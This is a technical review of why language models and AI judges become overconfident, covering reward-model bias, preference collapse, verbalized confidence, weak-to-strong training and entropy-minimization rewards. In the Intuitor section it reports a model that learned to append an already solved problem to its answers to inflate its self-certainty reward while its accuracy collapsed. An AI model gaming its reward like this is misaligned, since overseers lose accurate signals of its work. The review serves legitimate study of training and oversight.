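The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added a line to the end of each response giving a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. In the best-controlled test, the two responses were identical apart from this line. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the response was a chosen or a rejected one. When the better response had the low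 score and the worse one had the high score, the models rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without the scores.

Leng and colleagues also found that, on a set of common-sense questions, models stated a range of confidence levels before preference training but mostly levels near the top of the scale afterward. In their own training runs, standard RLHF generally improved accuracy but raised ECE and lowered AUROC. The fall in AUROC is evidence of lost discrimination, which neither the GPT-4 plots nor the temperature experiment measured.

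This bias can't be the whole explanation, at least not directly. The standard RLHF runs used prompts that never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had few if any scores to favour. The trained models still gave more overconfident scores when asked for them later. Perhaps the reward model also favours a confident tone, and a model trained to use that tone then gives higher scores too, but the experiment with added scores doesn't test this.

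Their first fix was to give the reward model extra training, so that it prefers high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, $\Delta$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, these effects reverse.

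Both fixes lowered ECE and raised AUROC compared with standard RLHF, with little or no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the first fix cut Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. Neither fix needs correct answers, which saves the work of collecting them, but it also means that both teach a model to be confident when the reward model gives its response a high score. The adjusted reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $s$, so a model that is even slightly more likely than not to score above average does best by stating 100%.

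### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer a different explanation, which they call preference collapse. Suppose 60% of people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. A model that matched human preferences would give $y_w$ 60% of the probability it assigns to the two. Preference training tends to push the share higher than that:

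$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

They argue that the habit spreads to choices outside the training data. On a multiple-choice question, the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. If this is correct, it is especially bad for AI judges, because a judge picking A or B is making the same kind of choice.

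The explanation fits the DPO result on Mistral-7B, but it doesn't explain the harm to calibration that Zhu and colleagues found from instruction tuning, which doesn't use pairs of responses. This explanation and the reward-model one could both be true, since a model could learn both to favour one option too strongly and to sound sure of it.

To restore calibration, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on questions with known answers from the relevant subject. ECE fell from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7%. Confidence in wrong answers dropped a lot, while confidence in right answers rose slightly. Raising the temperature would have lowered confidence in both, so the fine-tuning seems to have improved discrimination as well as calibration. When the researchers kept training for higher accuracy, calibration began to worsen again, and they had to add a penalty for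 calibration error.

### Asking for a number instead

If post-training distorts token probabilities, one alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat, using three sets of factual questions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their own probabilities.

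Most of the companies didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers used agreement across ten runs in their place.

Asking for several possible answers, each with a probability, improved calibration most. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 when confidence was measured by agreement across runs, 0.201 when it stated its confidence in one answer, and 0.056 when it had to give four answers with probabilities. The researchers compare this to an old finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't help.

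The benefit was mainly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, where higher is better. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the three figures were 0.820, 0.843 and 0.815. Asking for four answers removed most of the inflated confidence but did not make errors easier to identify. For Claude 1 on trivia questions, asking for a number improved ECE from 0.074 to 0.049 but lowered the second measure from 0.915 to 0.839. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where both measures improved for GPT-4.

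They also checked how RLHF affected the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B, and found that both calibration and the ranking of answers generally got worse. Together with Leng and colleagues' AUROC results, this suggests that preference training often worsens the ranking as well as inflating confidence, although Kadavath and colleagues saw mostly inflation.

Stated confidence can also cluster at a few high values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values across a whole set of film-review sentences, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. If a judge's scores had that many ties, an organisation couldn't pick out the least certain 30% of its verdicts for checking.

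AUROC partly hides such ties because it counts each one as half a success. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that gives ties no credit, so a model that always states 100% scores 0 instead of 0.5. The paper studies on-policy distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's feedback on the small model's own outputs, and finds that this method also causes severe overconfidence. Anyone who trains a judge this way should check its confidence separately from its accuracy.

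### Confidence in its own answers

A chat model is also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents that answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models MMLU questions, each with one of the four possible answers. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, and in the other in the user's message. They then asked each model in three ways how confident it was in the answer.

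| Way of asking | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six open models | Same, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The researchers inserted every option in turn, so the models were rating answers they hadn't necessarily chosen. The effect comes from the label on the message, or perhaps partly from the wording, since the percentage prompt used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising the models' ratings of the user's answers.

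Moving the answer to the user's message improved calibration, often to about the level of the base model, but the models were still overconfident. Only one of the four options on a question can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. On average it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were labelled as the assistant's, and between 135% and 243% when they were labelled as the user's. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly under both labels, so the assistant label mostly inflates confidence that is already a weak guide to correctness.

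The risk is lower with the usual judge prompt, which puts the responses to be graded in the user's message even when the same model wrote them. It is greater when a model answers a question and then grades that answer in the same conversation. It may also affect any judge that gives a verdict and is then asked how sure it is, because the verdict is then the judge's own message. Starting a new conversation and presenting the verdict as someone else's would be easy to try, though the study tested only answers to questions, not verdicts.

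A new conversation won't solve everything, because Kadavath and colleagues found that even base models, with no assistant role to play, had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people. Models of every size could also tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model tends to make the mistakes it finds plausible. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped, especially with short answers.

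### Newer models

ConfidenceBench, a 200-question test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, gives some idea of how more recent chat models compare. It asks for confidence as a percentage. A quarter of its questions are meant to be impossible to answer for anyone who wasn't present, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers also tested one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

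For comparison, the table adds the Brier score a model would get by stating its average accuracy $a$ as its confidence every time, which is $a(1-a)$. If the model's actual score is lower, its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
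| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, tie on the Brier score. Gemini's score comes largely from answering correctly more often, while Opus benefits more from giving lower confidence to answers that are more likely to be wrong. The human tester benefited most from this. Opus was, if anything, slightly underconfident, so chat training doesn't inevitably cause severe overconfidence.

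Claude Opus 4.1 is one of five models with a worse Brier score than random guessing at 25% confidence (0.1875), but that comparison is a little unfair. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated, so it scores fairly well despite knowing nothing, whereas Opus 4.1's confidence was still informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models tested, has a more serious problem because its confidence was inflated and also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It put nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence.

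The companies have since released newer models. The test may also overstate a model's discrimination, because the kiosk question is obviously a guess and a judge's doubtful cases are rarely so easy to recognise.

More reasoning seemed to help on this benchmark, where GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found the reverse on 300 questions from prediction markets, where GPT-5.2 was worse calibrated at its highest reasoning setting. Reasoning can settle a calculation, but it often can't predict what will happen next month, and a long argument may only make one outcome look more certain. The five models in that study were right 64% to 69% of the time overall, and only about 73% of the time when they claimed more than 90% confidence.

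## Weak-to-strong generalization: a confidence term that raised accuracy

Overconfidence was a side effect of Constitutional AI and chat training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) deliberately rewarded a model for confidence, and its accuracy rose sharply on many tasks, which makes their experiment the strongest early case for confidence pressure.

Researchers at OpenAI wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so they used a small model to represent the human supervisor and a large one to represent the more capable model.

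### Training on a weaker model's labels

The small model, or supervisor, first trains on correct labels. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the large model, or student, trains on those labels. Separately, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how close the student gets to it:

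$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They tested the models on chess puzzles, 22 public language datasets, and reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred. Reward modelling is a form of judging, and the language tasks are close to it because the researchers turned them into yes-or-no questions, many of which asked whether a proposed answer was correct.

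Students trained only on weak labels nearly always beat their supervisors. But they also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes, and in many cases agreed with a supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right.

### The confidence term

To discourage this copying, Burns and colleagues added a second part to the training loss. Write $w$ for the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes", $s$ for the student's, and $\hat{s}$ for the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

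$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(w, s) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\hat{s}, s)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between a target $t$ and a prediction $s$:

$$\text{CE}(t, s) = -t \ln s - (1-t)\ln(1-s)$$

The first term of the loss trains the student to match the weak label, and the second trains it to be more certain of whatever it already predicts. Together they are equivalent to training on a single mixed target, $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha\hat{s}$.

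Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student's probability is 0.7, which rounds to 1. Without the extra term, the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student's answer from "yes" to "no". With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and the student can keep its answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.825, so training makes the student more confident in "yes" even though the weak label favors "no".

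The term is the same whether the student or the weak label is right, so it raises accuracy only if the student tends to be right when they disagree. That is plausible when the student learned far more in pretraining. The researchers also increased $\alpha$ gradually over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominated at the start. They set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of each batch rounded to 1, because "yes" and "no" were about equally common in their datasets.

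### The assumption behind it

The term is closely related to entropy minimization, which trains a model to make its own predictions more concentrated. The method dates from 2004, when Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed it for cases with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their training maximises

$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

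The first sum rewards fitting the labels, and the second penalises uncertainty on the unlabelled examples, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty.

A classifier is least certain near the boundary it draws between classes, so it can reduce its total uncertainty by moving that boundary to a region with few examples. This helps if such a gap really does separate the classes, and Grandvalet and Bengio point out that unlabelled examples become less informative as the classes overlap. In their tests on artificial data with two clusters, penalizing uncertainty reduced the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known. The penalty helped most when the clusters barely overlapped.

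They also tried data where the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. The penalty did no harm there, but only because they chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on labelled examples, which drove $\lambda$ close to zero. People supervising a model on work they can't evaluate would have no correct labels for such a check. Burns and colleagues had correct labels and used them many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of that process.

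For an AI judge, the assumption means that nearly every comparison has a clear winner. That is reasonable when one of two calculations contains an error, but less so when the choice is between two decent essays.

### Results

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the confidence term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

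The confidence term helped less, or did harm, when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor. It also did little on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

The confidence term's success also depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy. In one test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so that the student could simply repeat it. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from roughly 0.8 to about 0.05 with the term, and from roughly 0.2 to almost zero without it. This could be a serious limitation, because future models may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

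Reward modelling, the task most like an AI judge's, was the hardest. Plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The best method there was extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, rather than the confidence term. It raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points.

### Later tests and alternatives

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, tested the confidence term on preference data, using GPT-2 and Qwen models. Compared with plain training, it improved accuracy on helpfulness for all six supervisor–student pairs, by 0.04 to 1.70 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on harmlessness for five of the six pairs, by up to 0.38 points, where the students were already above 92% and had little room to improve. At least with these smaller models, the gains on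 judging tasks were much smaller than those on the language tasks.

Other researchers changed how the student learns from the weak label. Standard cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probability equals the label. Reverse cross-entropy swaps their roles:

$$\text{RCE}(w, s) = -s \ln w - (1-s)\ln(1-w)$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so its lowest point is always at 0 or 1. For a weak label of 0.3, the loss is 0.61 if the student also gives 0.3 but only 0.36 if it gives 0. A label of 0.49 also pushes the student towards 0, but much less strongly. Reverse cross-entropy is therefore also a form of confidence pressure, because it rewards the student for being certain even when the weak label is close to 0.5.

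Reverse cross-entropy often improves accuracy. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, found that it matched or beat standard cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings with GPT-2 models choosing between responses. A related loss, reverse KL divergence, beat standard KL divergence in all 12. Reverse KL adds an entropy term, so the loss is again lowest when the model's prediction exactly matches the label, which puts less pressure on confidence. Yao, Yang and colleagues warn that it may still amplify extreme noise in the labels.

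Xu and colleagues found that reverse cross-entropy kept students accurate even when the supervisor's labels were compressed to within 0.0005 of 0.5. They then proposed a loss that uses reverse cross-entropy on the supervisor's least confident labels and standard cross-entropy on the rest. Either this loss or a fixed mixture of the two cross-entropies had the best accuracy for all 12 pairs, with one tie.

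They also offer a theoretical argument for confident students. Their upper bound on the student's error falls as the entropy of its predictions falls, all else being equal. But the bound also has a term that grows as the student moves away from a kind of average over possible supervisors, and more extreme predictions can move it further away. So the result doesn't show that a student gets better simply by becoming more certain.

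In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used the student's doubt instead of training it away. Building on an idea from Kadavath and colleagues, they trained the student to predict the probability that it knew the answer to a question. If that probability was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The student was Qwen-14B, and the figures below are PGRs.

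| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain training | Confidence term | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The confidence term helped in four of the six cases. In one case, BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it left the student less accurate than the supervisor. Selective labels did best every time, but they require correct answers from another dataset to teach the student what it knows.

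The student's estimate of its own knowledge can also fail on a different kind of question. After training on ARC, a set of science questions, the estimate had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and 0.79 on BoolQ, but 0.48 on the maths problems in GSM8K, about the same as guessing.

### Does the student's doubt survive?

Burns and colleagues report no calibration figures for their students. They say the supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated, but this doesn't show that the students trained on those labels were. Accuracy and PGR depend only on the student's final answer, so a correct "yes" scores the same at 51% confidence as at 99%. A student with a PGR of nearly 80% could therefore be well calibrated or have its confidence saturated near 0% or 100%.

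The loss itself gives some reason to worry. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, a student that matched its targets exactly would have this confidence in its answer:

$$0.75 + 0.25 \times \text{the supervisor's probability for that answer}$$

This target can never fall below 75%, and it varies only with the supervisor's confidence, not with whether the student was 55% or 95% sure beforehand. Average calibration might still be good. If the student is right 90% of the time and its supervisor gives its answers 65% on average, the student's average confidence would be 91%. But its confidence could no longer be used to identify cases that were close to a coin flip. Real students don't match their targets exactly, so this calculation shows the direction of the pressure, not its measured effect.

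In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of students trained without the confidence term. The students were small GPT-2 and Pythia models trained to judge which of two responses was more harmless. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. Training for longer on the weak labels made students more like their supervisors, which lowered both their ECE and their accuracy.

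The same paper proves a limit on how much worse than its supervisor's a student's calibration can be. For two options, it works out as

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}} + \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the average KL divergence between their predictions, a measure of how much they disagree. If the supervisor gave 0.70 and the student 0.76 on every case, the student's ECE could be up to about 0.10 higher. With the 0.3 and 0.7 of the earlier example, the margin is 0.54, which guarantees almost nothing. The confidence term works by letting the student disagree, so it weakens this guarantee. That doesn't prove that calibration gets worse, since a student can also disagree by being more accurate. Comparing the AUROC and Brier scores of students trained with and without the term would test it directly.

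If the term only inflates confidence, a well-calibrated supervisor might help correct the overconfidence afterwards. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but better-calibrated model to adjust a stronger one without correct labels. Suppose the strong model gives a 10% chance to half of a set of events and 70% to the other half, while a calibrated weak model gives 50% to all of them. The strong model's average is 40%, but since the weak model is calibrated, half the events should happen, so the strong model's probabilities must be 10 points too low on average. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which here gives 20% and 80%. As long as the weak model is calibrated, this adjustment is guaranteed to improve the strong model's expected Brier score.

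Kong and colleagues applied this method to three families of 8-billion-parameter models, using each base model to correct its chat version. This cut ECE by more than 40% on common benchmarks, though the models were answering multiple-choice questions, not judging. Like any recalibration, the method could reduce a student's inflated confidence but couldn't recover a ranking that the confidence term had erased.

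## Entropy minimization: training a model on its own certainty

Weak-to-strong training combined its confidence term with labels from a weaker model. In 2025, several research groups dropped the labels and rewarded language models only for their own certainty. The models got better at mathematics, at least for a while.

These models were solving problems rather than judging. But a judge trained this way would face pure confidence pressure, because no part of the reward would depend on whether its verdict was right.

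### Rewards that need no answers

The methods differ only in the reward. In each, the model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution gets a reward, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

RENT, which Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards low entropy. If a solution has $T$ tokens and $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the vocabulary at token $t$, the reward is

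$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

The highest possible reward is zero, when the model is certain of every token. A close relative, EM-RL, uses either this reward or the average log-probability of the tokens $y_t$ that the model actually wrote, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) set out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t(y_t)$$

Intuitor, the method of Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards "self-certainty". This is the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform distribution $U$, which gives each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability:

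$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} \ln\bigl(|V|\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

Unlike the entropy reward, self-certainty has no upper limit. With only two options, raising the probability of one from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.05 to the entropy reward but 1.15 to self-certainty (both in natural logarithms).

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) bases its reward on final answers rather than token probabilities. It samples several solutions to each problem, takes the most common answer as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in that answer and 0 to the rest. This trains the model to give the same answer more often across repeated runs, which is one measure of its confidence.

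### What the models gained

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared these rewards on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME is a hard US school competition with 30 problems a year. The averages cover these two benchmarks and three others.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.2% | 11.0% | 50.2% |
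| Random | 77.4% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Correct answer format only | 77.4% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 78.3% | 20.0% | 55.5% |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 82.2% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 82.3% | 27.0% | 57.7% |

Random rewards and rewards for putting the answer in the required format each produced about a third of RENT's average gain, so some of the improvement has little to do with certainty. For most benchmarks, the model also trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, which has a separate test set. On GSM8K, RENT raised this model's score only from 90.6% to 91.1%, although it raised the score of a weaker model, Mistral-7B, from 38.1% to 49.2%.

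Some of the other gains are larger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in training rewards, reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with Intuitor and compared it with the same training on correct answers. Intuitor raised the MATH500 score from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 63.6%. On a programming benchmark, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct maths answers lowered it to 8.5%.

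*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme result. Minimizing entropy directly on a single problem for ten training steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 53.0% to 78.8%. The training used no answer, but the researchers did use answers to choose the problem, since they looked for one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Results varied by up to a factor of two between random seeds under otherwise identical settings. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than one point on average.

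Ten training steps are too few to teach a model much mathematics, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the method reshapes the model's output distribution without teaching it anything new. After step 10, the entropy kept falling, but the scores fell too.

### Did the certainty stay informative?

Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that it did. They compared self-certainty on right and wrong solutions to MATH500 problems, using a rank test that measures much the same thing as AUROC. Training raised self-certainty overall, whether it rewarded correct answers or self-certainty. But the model trained with Intuitor separated right from wrong solutions most clearly. Confidence pressure didn't destroy discrimination, at least in a fairly short run on problems like those in training.

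The result depends on averaging entropy over the whole solution. Before training, Prabhudesai and colleagues compared how well the entropy of different tokens tracked accuracy. The last stretch of the solution tracked it well, but the tokens of the final answer tracked it poorly. A judge's verdict corresponds to that final answer, and Qi and colleagues saw the same contrast in judges between the written analysis and the verdict tokens.

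Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong, and that such calibration errors can cause RENT to "fail catastrophically". Zhao and colleagues also saw their method fail when they took the self-certainty scores from a frozen copy of the original model. By about step 100, the model in training had learned to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its score but wrecked its accuracy. Training stayed stable when the scores came from the current version of the model.

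### How certainty feeds on itself

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the danger with a simple calculation for the majority reward. As with RLHF, if the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength $\beta$, the best possible trained model multiplies each solution's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Here $r$ is 1 for solutions that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others. If the majority answer starts with total probability $p$, one fully optimized round gives it

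$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, that factor is about 2.72:

| Starting belief | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

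In three rounds of entropy minimization, a model's confidence in an answer rises from 0.55 to 0.96 without any new evidence, and it rises just as fast when the answer is wrong.

In this idealized version, every round adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the cases stay in the same order. Recalibration could restore the original confidence by subtracting 3 from each case's log-odds, but that would require precise measurements of the new probabilities, which are hard to get from repeated sampling. Before training, ten runs on the 0.55 case would all agree about 0.3% of the time. After three rounds, they would all agree 67% of the time, so most cases that began close to a coin flip would look unanimous.

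He and colleagues prove that repeating the process drives the probability of the majority answer to 1. In the limit, the model writes only solutions that end in the original majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before. A judge trained this way would still vary its arguments but would always reach the same verdict on a given case.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes during training, which requires many samples per problem, and that every update makes this answer more likely. Real training takes one partial step per round instead of optimizing fully, so the table shows the direction of the change but not its speed. However, penalties are usually much weaker than $\beta = 1$, which allows faster change. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 and Prabhudesai and colleagues used 0.001, so the small training steps slow the process more than the penalty does.

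### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority rewards and once with correct answers. At first, the model trained with majority rewards scored as well as or better than the one trained with correct answers on three competition benchmarks. As training continued, its answers became more consistent with each other, but its rewards matched the correct answers less often and its benchmark scores fell.

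The researchers varied four training settings across five kinds of certainty reward. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. They then combined the most stable choices they had found, but training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty failed most gradually. Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because a model can lower its average entropy by padding a solution with text it can easily predict. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes a more extreme case from earlier work on majority rewards, in which the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

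He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training raised the model's confidence in the answer that was already most likely.

How soon training collapses varies widely between models. With majority rewards, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the small Qwen model already trained on a reasoning model's solutions remained stable throughout. Models that lasted longer also gained more from training on correct answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide across several kinds of imperfect reward, including self-generated ones. Qwen models improved on maths and science but not on graph problems,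 which are rare in training data, and Llama models failed on all three. A small Llama model was able to learn from the same rewards after first being taught to write out its reasoning.

Both results suggest that certainty works as a reward only where it already tracks accuracy. Developers could check this before training a judge this way by computing the AUROC of the untrained judge's confidence on a few hundred verdicts with known answers.

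Average scores can hide the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained on rewards of this kind lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Why more problems make it worse

Training on fewer problems can avoid collapse. When He and colleagues trained on random subsets of the same problems for 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable and runs with 512 or more collapsed. They think that a model can memorize a few dozen answers without changing much else. They also trained on 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model gave its wrong answers more and more consistently, yet its scores on other competition problems improved.

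A small training set protects the model's general ability but doesn't keep its confidence from rising on the questions in that set. With 32 ordinary problems, agreement quickly approached 100%.

Ding explains the effect of size with a model in which every problem has just two possible answers, like a judge's choice between A and B. Write $z_i$ for the log-odds of the first answer on problem $i$, and $p$ for the matching probability. If the model samples three answers and rewards the majority, the average push on the log-odds is

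$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push toward certainty is zero at 50% confidence, strongest at 79%, and weak again near certainty. Over a long training run, the doubtful cases therefore catch up with the confident ones, so the result looks more like saturation than the orderly inflation in the earlier table.

With $N$ problems, each has its own parameter, and all of them share one more. The shared parameter stands for anything that moves every answer in the same direction, such as a general preference for the first option. If $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the sharing, then

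$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. Each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training, but the shared parameter feels the push from all of them.

At the start, half the problems lean each way and the average push is zero. Sampling noise soon tips the balance slightly. While most problems are still undecided, with neither answer above 79%, that small tilt grows. Each problem is meanwhile hardening around its own answer, and once it has hardened it resists the tilt. More problems slow the hardening but not the tilt. Beyond a critical number, the tilt wins and every problem gets the same answer:

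$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\bigl(F_{\max}/F(a)\bigr)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the first random tilt, $F_{\max}$ is the strongest possible push, and $F(a)$ is the push at the problems' starting confidence. In simulations with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% below that number but fell to 50% above it, while the reward rose to its maximum. The critical number is close to He and colleagues' 512, but this means little because the value of $\lambda$ was a free choice.

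Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three, a task that happens to resemble pairwise judging. A plain network often collapsed. A second version ran on the digits in both orders and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any general preference for one answer. This version collapsed only after Ding added such a preference back in.

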